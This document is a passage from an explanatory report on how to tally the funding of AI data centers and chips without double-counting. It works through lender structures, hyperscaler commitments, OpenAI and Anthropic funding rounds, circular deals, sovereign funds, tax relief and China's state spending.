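If Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle can sell the chips, and Broadcom has guaranteed to make up the difference if they sell for less than the debt still owed. This guarantee let the senior lenders, who are repaid first, accept an interest rate close to what Broadcom pays. Hepp describes the senior notes as a claim on Broadcom's guarantee and the junior notes as a claim on the chips, which suggests the guarantee mainly protects the senior lenders.

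Suppose the vehicle defaults while it still owes $24 billion on senior notes and $6 billion on junior notes, and Broadcom guarantees only the senior notes. If the chips sell for $12 billion, the senior lenders get all of it, Broadcom pays them the remaining $12 billion and the junior lenders get nothing. If the chips sell for $27 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the junior lenders recover half their money.

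Hepp's main criticism is that Broadcom's promise would be weakest when lenders needed it most. Broadcom earns its money from AI chips, and used chips would probably be cheapest after a fall in demand for AI, when several developers might be defaulting at once. Meta's guarantee depends much less on AI because most of Meta's revenue comes from advertising. Buildings also last longer than chips. Hepp notes that faster chips displace older ones every two or three years, and that nobody yet knows what used chips are worth.

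Hepp also writes that the arrangement keeps the debt off Anthropic's books. This is probably true of the $35 billion, but Anthropic may still have to report a liability for the lease once it begins. Adding that liability to the vehicle's debt would count the same chips twice.

| | Hyperion | Anthropic's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower | Beignet Investor | Apollo and Blackstone's vehicle |
| Lenders | PIMCO, BlackRock and other bond investors | Buyers of senior and junior notes |
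| Owner | Blue Owl's funds 80%, Meta 20% | Apollo's financing arm |
| Who pays rent | Meta, from 2029 | Anthropic |
| Who covers a shortfall | Meta, up to a cap | Broadcom, mainly for senior lenders |
| Who loses if that fails | Equity owners, then bondholders | Owner and junior lenders, then senior lenders |

### Choosing a category

No hyperscaler borrowed the money in either deal, so neither is hyperscaler debt in the ordinary sense. Each deal's category depends on how the analyst sorts debt.

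| Sorted by | Hyperion | Anthropic's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Type of borrower | Project finance | Equipment leasing |
| Who bought or arranged it | Bond funds | Private credit |
| Source of repayment | Asset-backed debt | Asset-backed debt |
| What the money bought | Data-center finance | Chip-backed debt |
| Whose credit lenders rely on | Hyperscaler | Chip maker, for the senior notes |

World Finance describes Hyperion's debt as loans from private credit funds, and Greenberg Traurig calls it one of the largest private debt offerings ever completed. The debt only partly fits the usual definition of private credit. Beignet sold it privately, but PIMCO resold more than $1 billion of it within days at more than 110 cents on the dollar, and the prices appeared in Trace, the US reporting system for bond trades. A separate row for privately placed bonds would be more accurate than "private credit"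 or "corporate bonds". The Anthropic vehicle is closer to private credit, though its senior notes have much in common with Broadcom's bonds.

The choice can affect a large part of the total, since the two deals together come to $62.3 billion, almost a third of the roughly $200 billion that Hepp assigns to private credit. The Anthropic vehicle's $35 billion is also easy to confuse with the $35 billion that, by Hepp's figures, specialist compute providers have borrowed against chips and other assets. Anthropic is not a specialist compute provider, so the match is probably a coincidence. If so, chip-backed debt in the wider sense is about $70 billion.

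Loans to specialist compute providers work like the Anthropic vehicle's debt, except that the provider owns the chips and rents out computing to several customers. Its lenders therefore also care who those customers are. World Finance mentions a $14 billion contract between Meta and CoreWeave, and one worth up to $19.4 billion between Microsoft and Nebius, a provider based in Amsterdam. If a provider spends $10 billion on chips, borrows $8 billion of that and signs a $14 billion contract to rent them out, the investment is still $10 billion, because the contract is income the provider expects to use to repay the loan.

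### One campus counted three times

Each party to Hyperion can publish an accurate figure for the same buildings. A survey of AI financing that takes these figures from different sources could add them together and count the buildings more than once without anyone noticing.

| Where the number comes from | Amount |
|---|---|
| Meta's lease commitments, first four years | $12.3 billion |
| Beignet's debt | $27.3 billion |
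| PIMCO's and BlackRock's investments | At least $21 billion |
| Sum | At least $60.6 billion |

The sum is more than twice the cost of the campus. PIMCO's and BlackRock's $21 billion is part of the $27.3 billion, counted from the lenders' side. Beignet will use Meta's rent to repay those lenders. Adding the $28 billion guarantee would bring the sum to almost $89 billion, and any bank loan to one of the funds would add another entry.

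Meta reports a maximum loss of $45.99 billion on the venture. This combines its investment so far, the money it still has to put in, the first four years' rent and the full guarantee. Meta could in principle lose all of this if it paid four years' rent and then left a campus that had become worthless. The figure is a reasonable measure of Meta's risk, but it is 70% larger than the planned spending on the buildings.

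Fund holdings cause a further problem because their value changes. PIMCO's $18 billion of bonds gained about $1.8 billion when the price rose to 110, but the project in Louisiana received none of that gain, and none of the money that investors paid PIMCO for bonds. An analyst should count the amount that Beignet originally raised, and use fund reports only to find out who supplied it.

### How the BIS reached $200 billion

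The BIS count of private credit uses lenders' records instead of individual projects. Aldasoro and colleagues added up private credit funds' outstanding loans to companies that PitchBook labels "Artificial Intelligence", "Big Data" or "Cloud Tech". This is the best-documented figure for private lending to AI companies, but the labels describe a borrower's business, and the borrower may spend the loan on something very different.

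A company that sells accounting software over the internet could qualify as cloud technology without owning a single AI chip. The BIS does not discuss this problem, but its results suggest that it matters:

- Funds lent about $3 billion to companies with these labels in 2010, long before the current AI boom.
- The loans last 4.7 years on average, against 4.8 years in other sectors, and cost 6.2 percentage points more than a benchmark rate, against 6.1.
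- Only 46% of the loans have collateral. A lender to a data center would normally insist on it.

These look like ordinary loans to medium-sized companies. Hepp estimates that private lenders had lent over $500 billion to software companies by the end of 2025. If the three labels captured only a tenth of that, $50 billion of the BIS total, or about a quarter, would be software lending. Some software companies train AI models, so the correction should not remove all software loans.

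The BIS total may also leave out the largest data-center deals. PitchBook could easily classify a project company such as Beignet as real estate or infrastructure. Hyperion alone would have been about two-thirds of the $40 billion or so of new loans that the BIS counted for 2025. The $200 billion represents roughly 1,200 loans averaging $169 million, so most of them seem to be much smaller than Hyperion. PIMCO also bought Hyperion's debt for a range of funds and client accounts, many of which may not count as private credit funds.

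Some of these errors make the $200 billion too high and others make it too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on private lending for AI computing. Hepp's figure is similar, but it is a personal estimate and does not resolve the uncertainty. Comparing either figure with Morgan Stanley's $800 billion also makes little sense, because that is a forecast of new money over four years.

The BIS forecast is rougher still. It puts private credit to AI companies at $300–600 billion by 2030, based on projected growth in AI investment of 50–300%. Growth of 50% would turn $200 billion into $300 billion, but growth of 300% would give $800 billion. The 300% may have been meant as a share of current investment, which would give $600 billion. Either way, the method assumes that private lenders keep the same share of the market and that outstanding debt rises in line with annual spending. Debt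 can grow faster than that, because new loans add to old ones not yet repaid.

### Loans that repay other loans

Securitization often replaces a construction loan once tenants have moved in, because investors generally accept a lower rate on a building that is already earning rent. Suppose a developer borrows $8 billion to build a data center in 2026 and sells $9 billion of securities in 2028, using $8 billion to repay the loan and $1 billion toward another building. The two borrowings total $17 billion, but only $9 billion of that funded construction, so the analyst should record $8 billion in 2026 and $1 billion in 2028.

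The correct category for the $8 billion depends on what is being estimated. Construction lenders paid for the building, so they belong in an estimate of who funded AI investment. By 2028, the buyers of the securities bear the risk, so they belong in an estimate of who would lose money if the tenant left. Using the 2028 investors to describe 2026 would make securitization look like an important source of construction money, when it only replaced the construction loans.

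Data-center owners sold 27 asset-backed deals worth $13.3 billion in 2025, up 55% from the year before, according to World Finance. Some of the money raised in this market doesn't fund construction. In 2021, Blackstone raised $3.2 billion toward its $10 billion purchase of QTS, a company that already owned data centers, through the first sale of data-center securities backed by a commercial mortgage. Without details of each sale, the $13.3 billion is an upper limit on new construction money. Counting all of it as construction money hardly affects the overall split because it is small beside 2025 spending, although that could change if securitization grows as fast as Patkar and colleagues expected.

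### Why the Fed's $3 trillion is not more debt

The Federal Reserve's total of more than $3 trillion combines three kinds of commitment at seven technology companies. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) tried to reproduce the total from the companies' filings closest to the end of June 2026.

| Type of commitment | Amount | Largest examples |
|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not begun | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329.1 billion |
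| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707 billion; Nvidia, $279 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies, at their maximum | $0.115 trillion | Alphabet, $51.4 billion; Broadcom, $29 billion; Meta, $28 billion |
| Total | $3.18 trillion | |

The result is close to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the Federal Reserve's chart, which is roughly $3.07 trillion. Morgan Stanley's analysts made a similar count of the same seven companies and found $1.1 trillion of leases and $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think*. The three counts are close on leases but differ more on purchases, perhaps because companies describe their contracts differently.

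Guarantees make up only about 4% of the total, though they get much of the attention. The share rises to about 7% if it includes a guarantee of up to $105 billion that Nvidia gave for a campus in Ohio in August, after the June figures. Most of the total is the companies' own future rent and orders, and not all of that is for AI. Alphabet's $707 billion, for example, includes energy and content.

None of this can simply go on top of the $1.1 trillion of public debt that the Federal Reserve counts, for several reasons.

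The $1.14 trillion of rent is undiscounted, while debt already appears at roughly its present value. If the rent starts in two years and falls due evenly over the following 15, it is worth about $605 billion today at a discount rate of 7%.

Companies may never have to make some of the payments. Nvidia has to pay under its Ohio guarantee only if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to make up missed payments, and the guaranteed amount declines over 20 years. Companies could also renegotiate some contracts, according to Axios.

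Other companies have already borrowed against the same promises. Morgan Stanley's analysts explain that developers and suppliers can use a hyperscaler's lease or order to get a loan and build capacity before the hyperscaler pays anything. On the invented campus, adding the $8 billion of loans to the $18 billion of promised rent would give $26 billion for a $10 billion building. This total counts the same money twice, because the rent will repay the loans.

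The commitments can also overlap. Microsoft might order $10 billion of servers with Nvidia chips, and Nvidia might order $3 billion of memory to go in them. Both orders count toward the $3 trillion because both companies are among the seven, so together they add $13 billion, although Microsoft will pay only $10 billion for the hardware. World Finance reports that OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, and that Oracle had $248 billion of additional lease commitments, largely for AI data centers. A survey that added developers' commitments to hyperscalers' would count $548 billion, even though Oracle will use part of OpenAI's money to pay the rent.

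Broadcom's $29 billion of guarantees may include its promise to the lenders of Anthropic's vehicle. If so, part of the vehicle's $35 billion is also in the $3 trillion, and adding the two would count that part twice.

The total also leaves out the weaker companies whose failure could cause losses for the seven. At the Ohio campus, OpenAI is the tenant and SB Energy is the developer. Neither is among the seven, so the total excludes OpenAI's rent and SB Energy's spending.

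### A rule for counting each asset once

The simplest rule is to count money where it pays for a building or a chip, and to treat every other claim on that asset as information about the same money. In practice:

1. List the assets, such as one campus or one batch of chips, and write down what each cost in the period.
2. Find the company that paid the builder or chip maker, and record where that company got the money: its own cash, new debt or new equity.
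3. Leave out debt that repaid earlier debt, and money raised for interest, fees or reserves.
4. Note leases, purchase contracts and guarantees beside the asset, with no amount added to the total.
5. Use the holdings of funds, insurers and banks to replace a label such as "the vehicle's lenders" with the names of investors. Do not add them.
6. Check that the sources equal the cost of the asset. If they come to more, something is there twice or paid for something else.

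Hyperion costs $27 billion, of which Meta pays $5.4 billion and Beignet $21.6 billion. Beignet raised 90–92% of its money as debt, depending on whether its equity was $3 billion or $2.5 billion. If construction drew on debt and equity in those proportions, lenders supply about $19.5–19.8 billion, or 72–73% of the cost. Blue Owl's equity would then cover 7–8%, and Meta pays the remaining 20%.

That split is for an empty data center. By the common rule of thumb that equipment makes up three-quarters of the total cost, the equipped campus would cost about $108 billion. S&P puts the campus at 2.064 gigawatts, which gives a similar total of $103 billion at the $50 billion per gigawatt that World Finance quotes from Bank of America. Beignet's lenders would then have paid for 18–19% of the complete campus, and Meta would have to fund most of the rest with cash, its own bonds or another vehicle.

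An estimate should list the chips Anthropic rents as an entry of up to $35 billion, funded by the buyers of the notes. Anthropic's rent and Broadcom's guarantee belong in comments beside that entry. Apollo's vehicle owns the chips, so hyperscaler capex does not include them. An analyst working from a breakdown of hyperscaler spending should either add both the debt and the chips or leave both out.

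## Counting venture capital, supplier investments, sovereign funds and state support

Hyperion's lenders paid for particular buildings in Louisiana, but a frontier developer usually sells shares to fund the whole company. It may receive the money in installments, keep much of it in the bank, and spend the rest on wages or on renting chips that a cloud company has already bought. An analyst therefore needs to know how much of a funding round investors have paid, how much of that went to computing, and whether the same chips are already counted in another company's capex.

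### Announced, paid and spent

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. Other investors later brought the round to $122 billion. SoftBank paid its share in three installments of $10 billion, on April 1, July 1 and October 1, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese business news report. An estimate for the first half of the year should therefore include only the first installment. Darth Sahara's *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд* (2026) reported on August 1 that Amazon had paid its last $35 billion ahead of schedule. By early October the three companies had paid all $110 billion, or 90% of the round, according to IT之家's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026).

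Some announced money is never paid. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI but ended up investing $30 billion, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Counting both amounts would give $130 billion, more than four times what Nvidia paid.

The table compares the most that each recent deal could provide with what investors have paid.

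| Deal | Maximum | Paid | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main 2026 round | $122 billion | At least $110 billion by early October | Due from smaller investors, who may also have paid |
| OpenAI's November round | $20 billion | $11 billion | Still being raised |
| Google's 2026 agreement with Anthropic | $30 billion | $10 billion by June | Depends on Anthropic's revenue and certain computing agreements |
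| Amazon's 2026 agreement with Anthropic | $25 billion | $5–10 billion | Mostly depends on delivery of computing capacity |
| Broadcom's notes for Anthropic | $42 billion | Never in cash | Covers chip rent only |

The November figures come from Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Together with the main round, they put the money OpenAI received in 2026 at $121 billion or more. The terms for Google and Amazon come from Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, which examines the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO).

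Amazon's row is a range because the sources disagree. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon had invested about $8 billion from 2023 onward and then another $5 billion, for a total of about $13 billion, and had committed up to $20 billion more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts the amount invested at $18 billion. The $5 billion difference matches an option described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon may have used the option, or the higher total may include it by mistake.

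### Payment without cash

Investors can also contribute computing instead of cash. In 2023 the news site Semafor reported that a large part of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI took the form of cloud computing purchases. Adding these cloud credits to a total that already includes Microsoft's capex would double-count the Microsoft servers that provide the computing.

Broadcom's notes are a more recent case. An Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom, and Anthropic can cover the quarterly rent with notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. Under the agreement, "in no event" will Broadcom pay out cash under the notes (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter. At that rate, a note covering $1 billion of rent would grow to $1.56 billion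 after five years.

The notes let Anthropic defer up to $42 billion in rent, but they do not fund any additional chips. Adding this amount to the funding round totals would wrongly count it as cash from Broadcom.

### How much shareholders' money has reached computing

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. The company has therefore spent only about $10 billion more than it has earned, on everything from wages to chips. Counting the full $141 billion as money spent on AI computing would be wrong by more than 90%.

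Zinner reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $9 billion. The company also had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. If revenue is applied to computing first, customers paid for all of Anthropic's computing in those six months. A year earlier, the costs were about twice its revenue, so investors or lenders had to cover at least half of them.

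Most of the $131 billion will probably pay for computing later. Anthropic's amended filing commits it to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver. The money on hand would cover 47% of these minimums, some of which run until 2036. An estimate should count shareholders' money in the year the company spends it, even if the funding round closed years before.

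Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares in its IPO at $70–78 each, which would raise $56–62.5 billion before fees, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17. Existing shareholders planned to sell about 24 million more, but they would keep the $1.7–1.8 billion from those shares, so it would not fund any computing. Google also has an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares alongside the offering. Any amount it spends this way would be subtracted from the financing it still owes, so counting both in full would count the same money twice.

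OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. It received the $121 billion in 2026, but that figure is weak evidence of how much it has spent on computing.

Money raised by xAI, which trains the Grok models, has been harder to trace since SpaceX absorbed the company in February 2026. A month earlier, xAI had announced a $20 billion round. SpaceX's AI division, which also includes the social network X, spent $12.7 billion on capex in 2025, according to Tunguz. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $7.72 billion, about three quarters of SpaceX's total capex, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. SpaceX then raised $75 billion in its IPO in June, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which is not a strong source.

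SpaceX now combines money from the xAI round, the IPO and its satellite internet profits, so how much of its AI computing each source funds depends on the attribution rule used, as it does at Amazon or Alphabet. Customer payments may soon be a larger source of funding than any of these. Anthropic has agreed to rent computing from SpaceX for about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, once all of it is running. That exceeds the AI division's entire capex in early 2026, although either company can cancel from early 2027 with 90 days' notice.

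### When the investor is also the supplier

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own shares in Anthropic, rent computing to it and sell its models to their own customers (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and makes many of the chips that Anthropic rents from others. Part of each investment can therefore return to the investor as sales.

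Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, and ordinary investors put in $5 billion. The developer builds a $15 billion data center, buying $9 billion of chips from the same chip maker and paying $6 billion to builders and other suppliers. The chips cost the chip maker $3 billion to produce.

| Way of counting | Chip maker | Other investors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross: money invested | $10 billion (67%) | $5 billion (33%) | $15 billion |
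| Net of chip sales | $1 billion (17%) | $5 billion (83%) | $6 billion |
| Net, plus the cost of making the chips | $4 billion (44%) | $5 billion (56%) | $9 billion |

The gross count is the right one for a breakdown of spending, because totals such as Morgan Stanley's include chips at the price the buyer paid. The net count is better for measuring how much cash came from outside the companies in the deal. The last row counts the chip maker's contribution as the cost of making the chips. This comes closest to the resources each side gave up, but it is the hardest to calculate because suppliers rarely disclose their margins on a single deal.

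Netting has to reduce the total as well as the supplier's contribution. Dividing the chip maker's net $1 billion by the gross $15 billion would give it a 7% share. With the other investors' 33%, that would leave 60% of the data center's funding unaccounted for.

Cloud companies need different treatment because they usually keep the equipment. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, spends $12 billion on a data center and then receives $10 billion in fees from the developer, the data center still cost $12 billion, which the cloud company's capex already includes. Adding the investment would wrongly raise the total to $22 billion. The investment only helps explain where the cloud company's later revenue came from.

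That investment still uses cash that could have gone to capex. Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion in the year to September 2026, which excludes purchases of shares in other companies. Amazon also paid $50 billion to OpenAI and at least $5 billion to Anthropic in that period, so it had to find at least $97 billion from savings, borrowing or other sources, more than twice its free cash flow deficit. Any of this money that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on Amazon's cloud will return to Amazon as operating cash.

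### Gains and offsets that are not funding

Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion in September 2026, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). It had paid no more than $18 billion for the stake, so the rest is an unrealized gain. The valuation is also uncertain. Part of the stake is convertible notes, which Amazon valued at $146.2 billion and Anthropic at $130.5 billion on the same day.

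A loan can also be repaid without a cash payment. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic, and when they fall due it can subtract them from money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. This would settle what each company owes the other for the amount offset, but it may not show clearly in either company's cash-flow statement. An analyst should count the original loan as funding when Amazon paid it out and ignore the offset.

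Filings are of limited help in finding these connections. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with the 2026 filings of its suppliers and investors and found 18 relationships, but both sides named only four of them. Alphabet's filings refer to a $20 billion commitment to "a private company". Someone who had only Alphabet's description of that commitment could easily count it and Google's agreement with Anthropic as separate deals.

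### The IMF's review of 14 deals

Vamvakidis and Wu report that the 14 circular deals in the IMF's October 2026 review exchanged about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt for $1.4 trillion of promised revenue. Stan (2026) writes in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that investors led by hyperscalers supplied the equity to financially weaker AI companies, which promised to buy services or chips.

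Adding the three figures would double-count some money, because companies will use some of the equity and debt to meet the revenue commitments. Subtracting them would also be misleading, because the $1.4 trillion falls due over many years, while investors have already paid some of the $950 billion and only promised the rest.

Even if every dollar of equity went back to the investors as sales, it would cover only 21% of the promised revenue. Equity and debt together would cover 68%. The remaining $450 billion or so would have to come from the AI companies' own customers or from new investors, so the common description of these deals as the same money going around in a circle is only partly right.

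The $650 billion of debt is also hard to classify. The companies that received the investment owe about $320 billion of it, and project companies, suppliers or other parties to the deals presumably owe the other $330 billion. Much of the total is probably already counted under bonds, private credit and project finance, so it should not become a new category.

The $1.4 trillion overlaps heavily with other lists of contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $730.4 billion of computing contracts signed by OpenAI and $671.5 billion by Anthropic. This commercial tracker counts contracts at their maximum value, so its total is best treated as an upper limit. It lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, while most of OpenAI's have no published cancellation terms.

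The IMF's main concern is that if a developer got into trouble, its investors would lose money on their shares and loans at the same time as they lost the sales they expected from it. In April 2026 the IMF thought circular financing had a modest effect on financial stability, but by October it named a fall in AI-related markets as one of three main risks.

### Sovereign money

A sovereign fund can buy shares in a developer, co-own a project, commit money to another investor's fund, or lend, and each of these appears differently in the figures.

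**Direct stakes** are the easiest to find, but investors seldom disclose the amounts. GIC, which manages much of Singapore's reserves, and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, was one of the co-leaders. Anthropic did not say how much GIC or MGX invested. MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority also put undisclosed sums into xAI's $20 billion January round. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, later said it had invested $3 billion in xAI. If that was part of the January round, Humain supplied 15% of it.

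**Joint ventures** often announce a large total that covers every partner and many years. MGX was one of four initial equity investors in Stargate, which OpenAI announced in January 2025 as a $500 billion program. In December 2025 an AI company owned by the Qatar Investment Authority agreed on a $20 billion venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield. Neither total is a measure of sovereign money, so an analyst should count only the state investor's share of what the venture has spent and exclude planned borrowing.

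**Fund commitments** are promises to supply cash when a fund manager asks for it. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, and the Kuwait Investment Authority joined the AI Infrastructure Partnership, a group formed by BlackRock, Microsoft and others. In October 2025 the partnership agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Most of that price goes to the previous owners for existing data centers, so it doesn't belong in an estimate of new construction.

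Loans from state investors are rarer in public records. In January 2026, Humain and Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund announced a framework for up to $1.2 billion in data center financing. The terms were not binding, so none of the money counted as funding until Humain borrowed it.

An investor can own shares in a company without having funded it. Norway's sovereign fund owns shares in all the large US technology companies, but it bought most of those shares from other investors, so the companies received no money from those trades.

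### How look-through changes the categories

In this example, a private equity fund is the outside sponsor of the $10 billion building on the invented campus. A sovereign fund supplied a quarter of the private credit fund's money and half of the private equity fund's.

| Source | As first reported | After look-through |
|---|---|---|
| Private credit | $8 billion (80%) | $6 billion (60%) |
| Private equity | $1.6 billion (16%) | $0.8 billion (8%) |
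| Hyperscaler | $0.4 billion (4%) | $0.4 billion (4%) |
| Sovereign fund | None | $2.8 billion (28%) |

The sovereign share rises from zero to 28% even though the same parties signed the contracts. Sovereign funding makes up 7% of the equipped $40 billion campus.

The result also depends on whether the funds borrow. If the credit fund had borrowed half of the $8 billion from banks, the sovereign fund's quarter would apply only to the other $4 billion. The sovereign fund would have supplied $1 billion of the loan instead of $2 billion, and its share of the building would fall to 18%. Private funds rarely publish a list of their investors, so the sovereign share of private credit and private equity is usually an assumption. A careful estimate gives a low figure that includes only known investments and a high figure that adds an assumed share of the funds.

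Look-through can also move money from equity to debt. SoftBank bought its OpenAI shares through an investment fund, SoftBank Vision Fund 2. The first Vision Fund raised most of its outside money from Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi, so it would be natural to assume that Gulf states were behind the second as well. Vision Fund 2 runs almost entirely on SoftBank's own money, and SoftBank borrowed much of what it gave OpenAI in 2026:

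- SoftBank borrowed the July installment of $10 billion under a bridge loan, a short-term loan that a borrower expects to replace, according to IT之家's *软银完成对OpenAI的100亿美元追加投资，10月1日将再投100亿美元* (2026).
- The October installment came from bonds sold in September. SoftBank raised $11.1 billion, a world record for high-yield corporate bonds, according to Newtalk's *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026).

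By November SoftBank had repaid the bridge loans, so the July money ultimately came from whatever SoftBank used to repay them. OpenAI received the money as equity each time and owes nothing to the bondholders. An estimate of how OpenAI is financed should therefore count the money as equity, but an estimate of who supplied it should attribute at least $10 billion to bond investors. Many published breakdowns would put the money under venture capital, in a category like Morgan Stanley's $350 billion of "other capital".

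### Which kinds of state support count

Governments help pay for AI computing in several ways, and only some of them supply money that a funding breakdown should count.

| Form of support | Does it count as funding? |
|---|---|
| Grants | Yes, when paid, if they buy AI computing |
| Public computing | Yes, at the full cost of the equipment |
| Government equity | Yes, unless it replaces a grant already counted |
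| Loans from state banks | Yes, as debt owed to the state |
| Guarantees | No, because another lender supplies the money |
| Tax relief | No, because it is already in the company's cash |

The United States has concentrated its direct spending on chip factories. In August 2025 the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. It funded the stake with $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had won under the CHIPS and Science Act but not yet received, and $3.2 billion from a separate defense program. Listing both the original grants and the new stake would count the same money twice. Neither belongs in an estimate limited to data centers.

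State loans often go to power supply. In November 2025 the US Department of Energy lent $1 billion to the utility Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity for 20 years. Unlike Morgan Stanley's total, McKinsey's would include this kind of spending. The word "guarantee" can also be misleading, because the department often guarantees loans made by the Federal Financing Bank. The bank is a government body, so those loans are state funding.

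European governments more often buy computers themselves. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany that researchers use partly for AI, has a budget of €500 million, half from the European Union and half from German governments. That budget includes running costs, so only part of it counts as capex. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Either amount is less than 1% of Meta's planned capex for 2026.

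Most of the money in Europe's larger announcements is private. In February 2025 the European Commission launched InvestAI, which aims to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI. Companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion of this, so public money could make up at most a quarter of the total. An analyst should wait for contracts before counting even the public share.

### What a tax break is worth

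Tax relief lets a company keep money it would otherwise have paid to the government. This money already appears in operating cash flow or as a lower price for equipment, so a separate row for tax relief would count it twice. An analyst can still list the relief beside the breakdown to show how much the state has given up.

Many US states exempt data-center equipment from sales tax. On the hypothetical campus, a 6% tax on $30 billion of equipment would add $1.8 billion, raising the total cost from $40 billion to $41.8 billion. Each funder's percentage is already a share of the lower, tax-exempt total. Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, gave up $928 million through its exemption in fiscal 2023, according to the state legislature's auditors.

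Federal tax law also lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year. At a 21% tax rate, deducting $30 billion of equipment lowers that year's tax by $6.3 billion. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save $1.26 billion a year, for the same total. The benefit of the first-year deduction is getting the money sooner, which is worth about $0.7 billion at a 7% discount rate. Reporting $6.3 billion as a subsidy would therefore overstate it almost ninefold.

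The immediate effect on cash is much larger than the subsidy. The company has about $5 billion more in the first year than with the slower deduction, and can spend it on more chips. It pays more tax in later years. Part of the hyperscalers' strong operating cash flow in 2025 and 2026 may therefore come from postponed tax.

Tax credits can be closer to grants. The United States gives chip factories a tax credit, which is worth 35% of the investment for those that open in 2026 or later. If a company owes too little tax to use the full credit, the government pays the rest in cash. Any cash paid counts as state funding, though for chip factories and not data centers.

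### China's state share

The most useful estimate for China is Bank of America's June 2025 forecast that the country would spend 600–700 billion yuan ($84–98 billion) on AI capex that year. The bank expected about 400 billion yuan to come from the government and about $24 billion (roughly 170 billion yuan) from the large internet companies. The state's share would be 57–67%, far higher than any comparable share in the United States or Europe.

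This is a bank's forecast from the middle of the year, not a count of payments. It leaves 30–130 billion yuan for everyone else, so the parts only roughly add up to the total. The figure for internet companies also looks low. Alibaba planned to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, or about 127 billion a year, and the Financial Times put the 2025 capex of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, at about 150 billion. Together that is 277 billion yuan, though not all of it is for AI. If the government did spend 400 billion, adding just these two companies' plans would put its share at 59%, and counting other private companies would lower it further. A state share of around half is plausible for 2025, but it could be well below that if the 400 billion is too high.

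The state's share depends on what counts as state money. China's large state-owned telephone companies build many data centers, but they pay for them partly with revenue from customers. Suppose that 100 billion of the 400 billion yuan is their own cash. Classifying it as company cash, as an analyst would for Amazon, would reduce the state's share from 57–67% to 43–50%. Both ranges are reasonable, since the higher one measures the spending the government controls and the lower one measures the public money it uses.

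Announcements about state funds and banks give much larger numbers that are less useful:

- The third phase of China's national chip fund has 344 billion yuan of registered capital. It invests in chip making, and its shareholders pay in their money over several years. Six large state banks agreed to supply about a third, so a count of state-bank money could include it again.
- A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan was set up in January 2025. The chip fund is one of its main investors, so adding the two funds counts some of the money twice.
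- Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, promised at least 1 trillion yuan of support for the AI industry over five years. This covers everything from robots to software, and much of it will be loans that companies may never take.

Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman, in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), found that Chinese government funds had invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. This figure is firmer than the announcements because it counts actual investments. It has a similar limit, though, because companies could spend the money on anything and most of them were not training frontier models.

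Some Chinese state support lowers data centers' running costs. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that use Chinese chips. The lower bills may persuade a company to build a data center, but they don't fund its construction.

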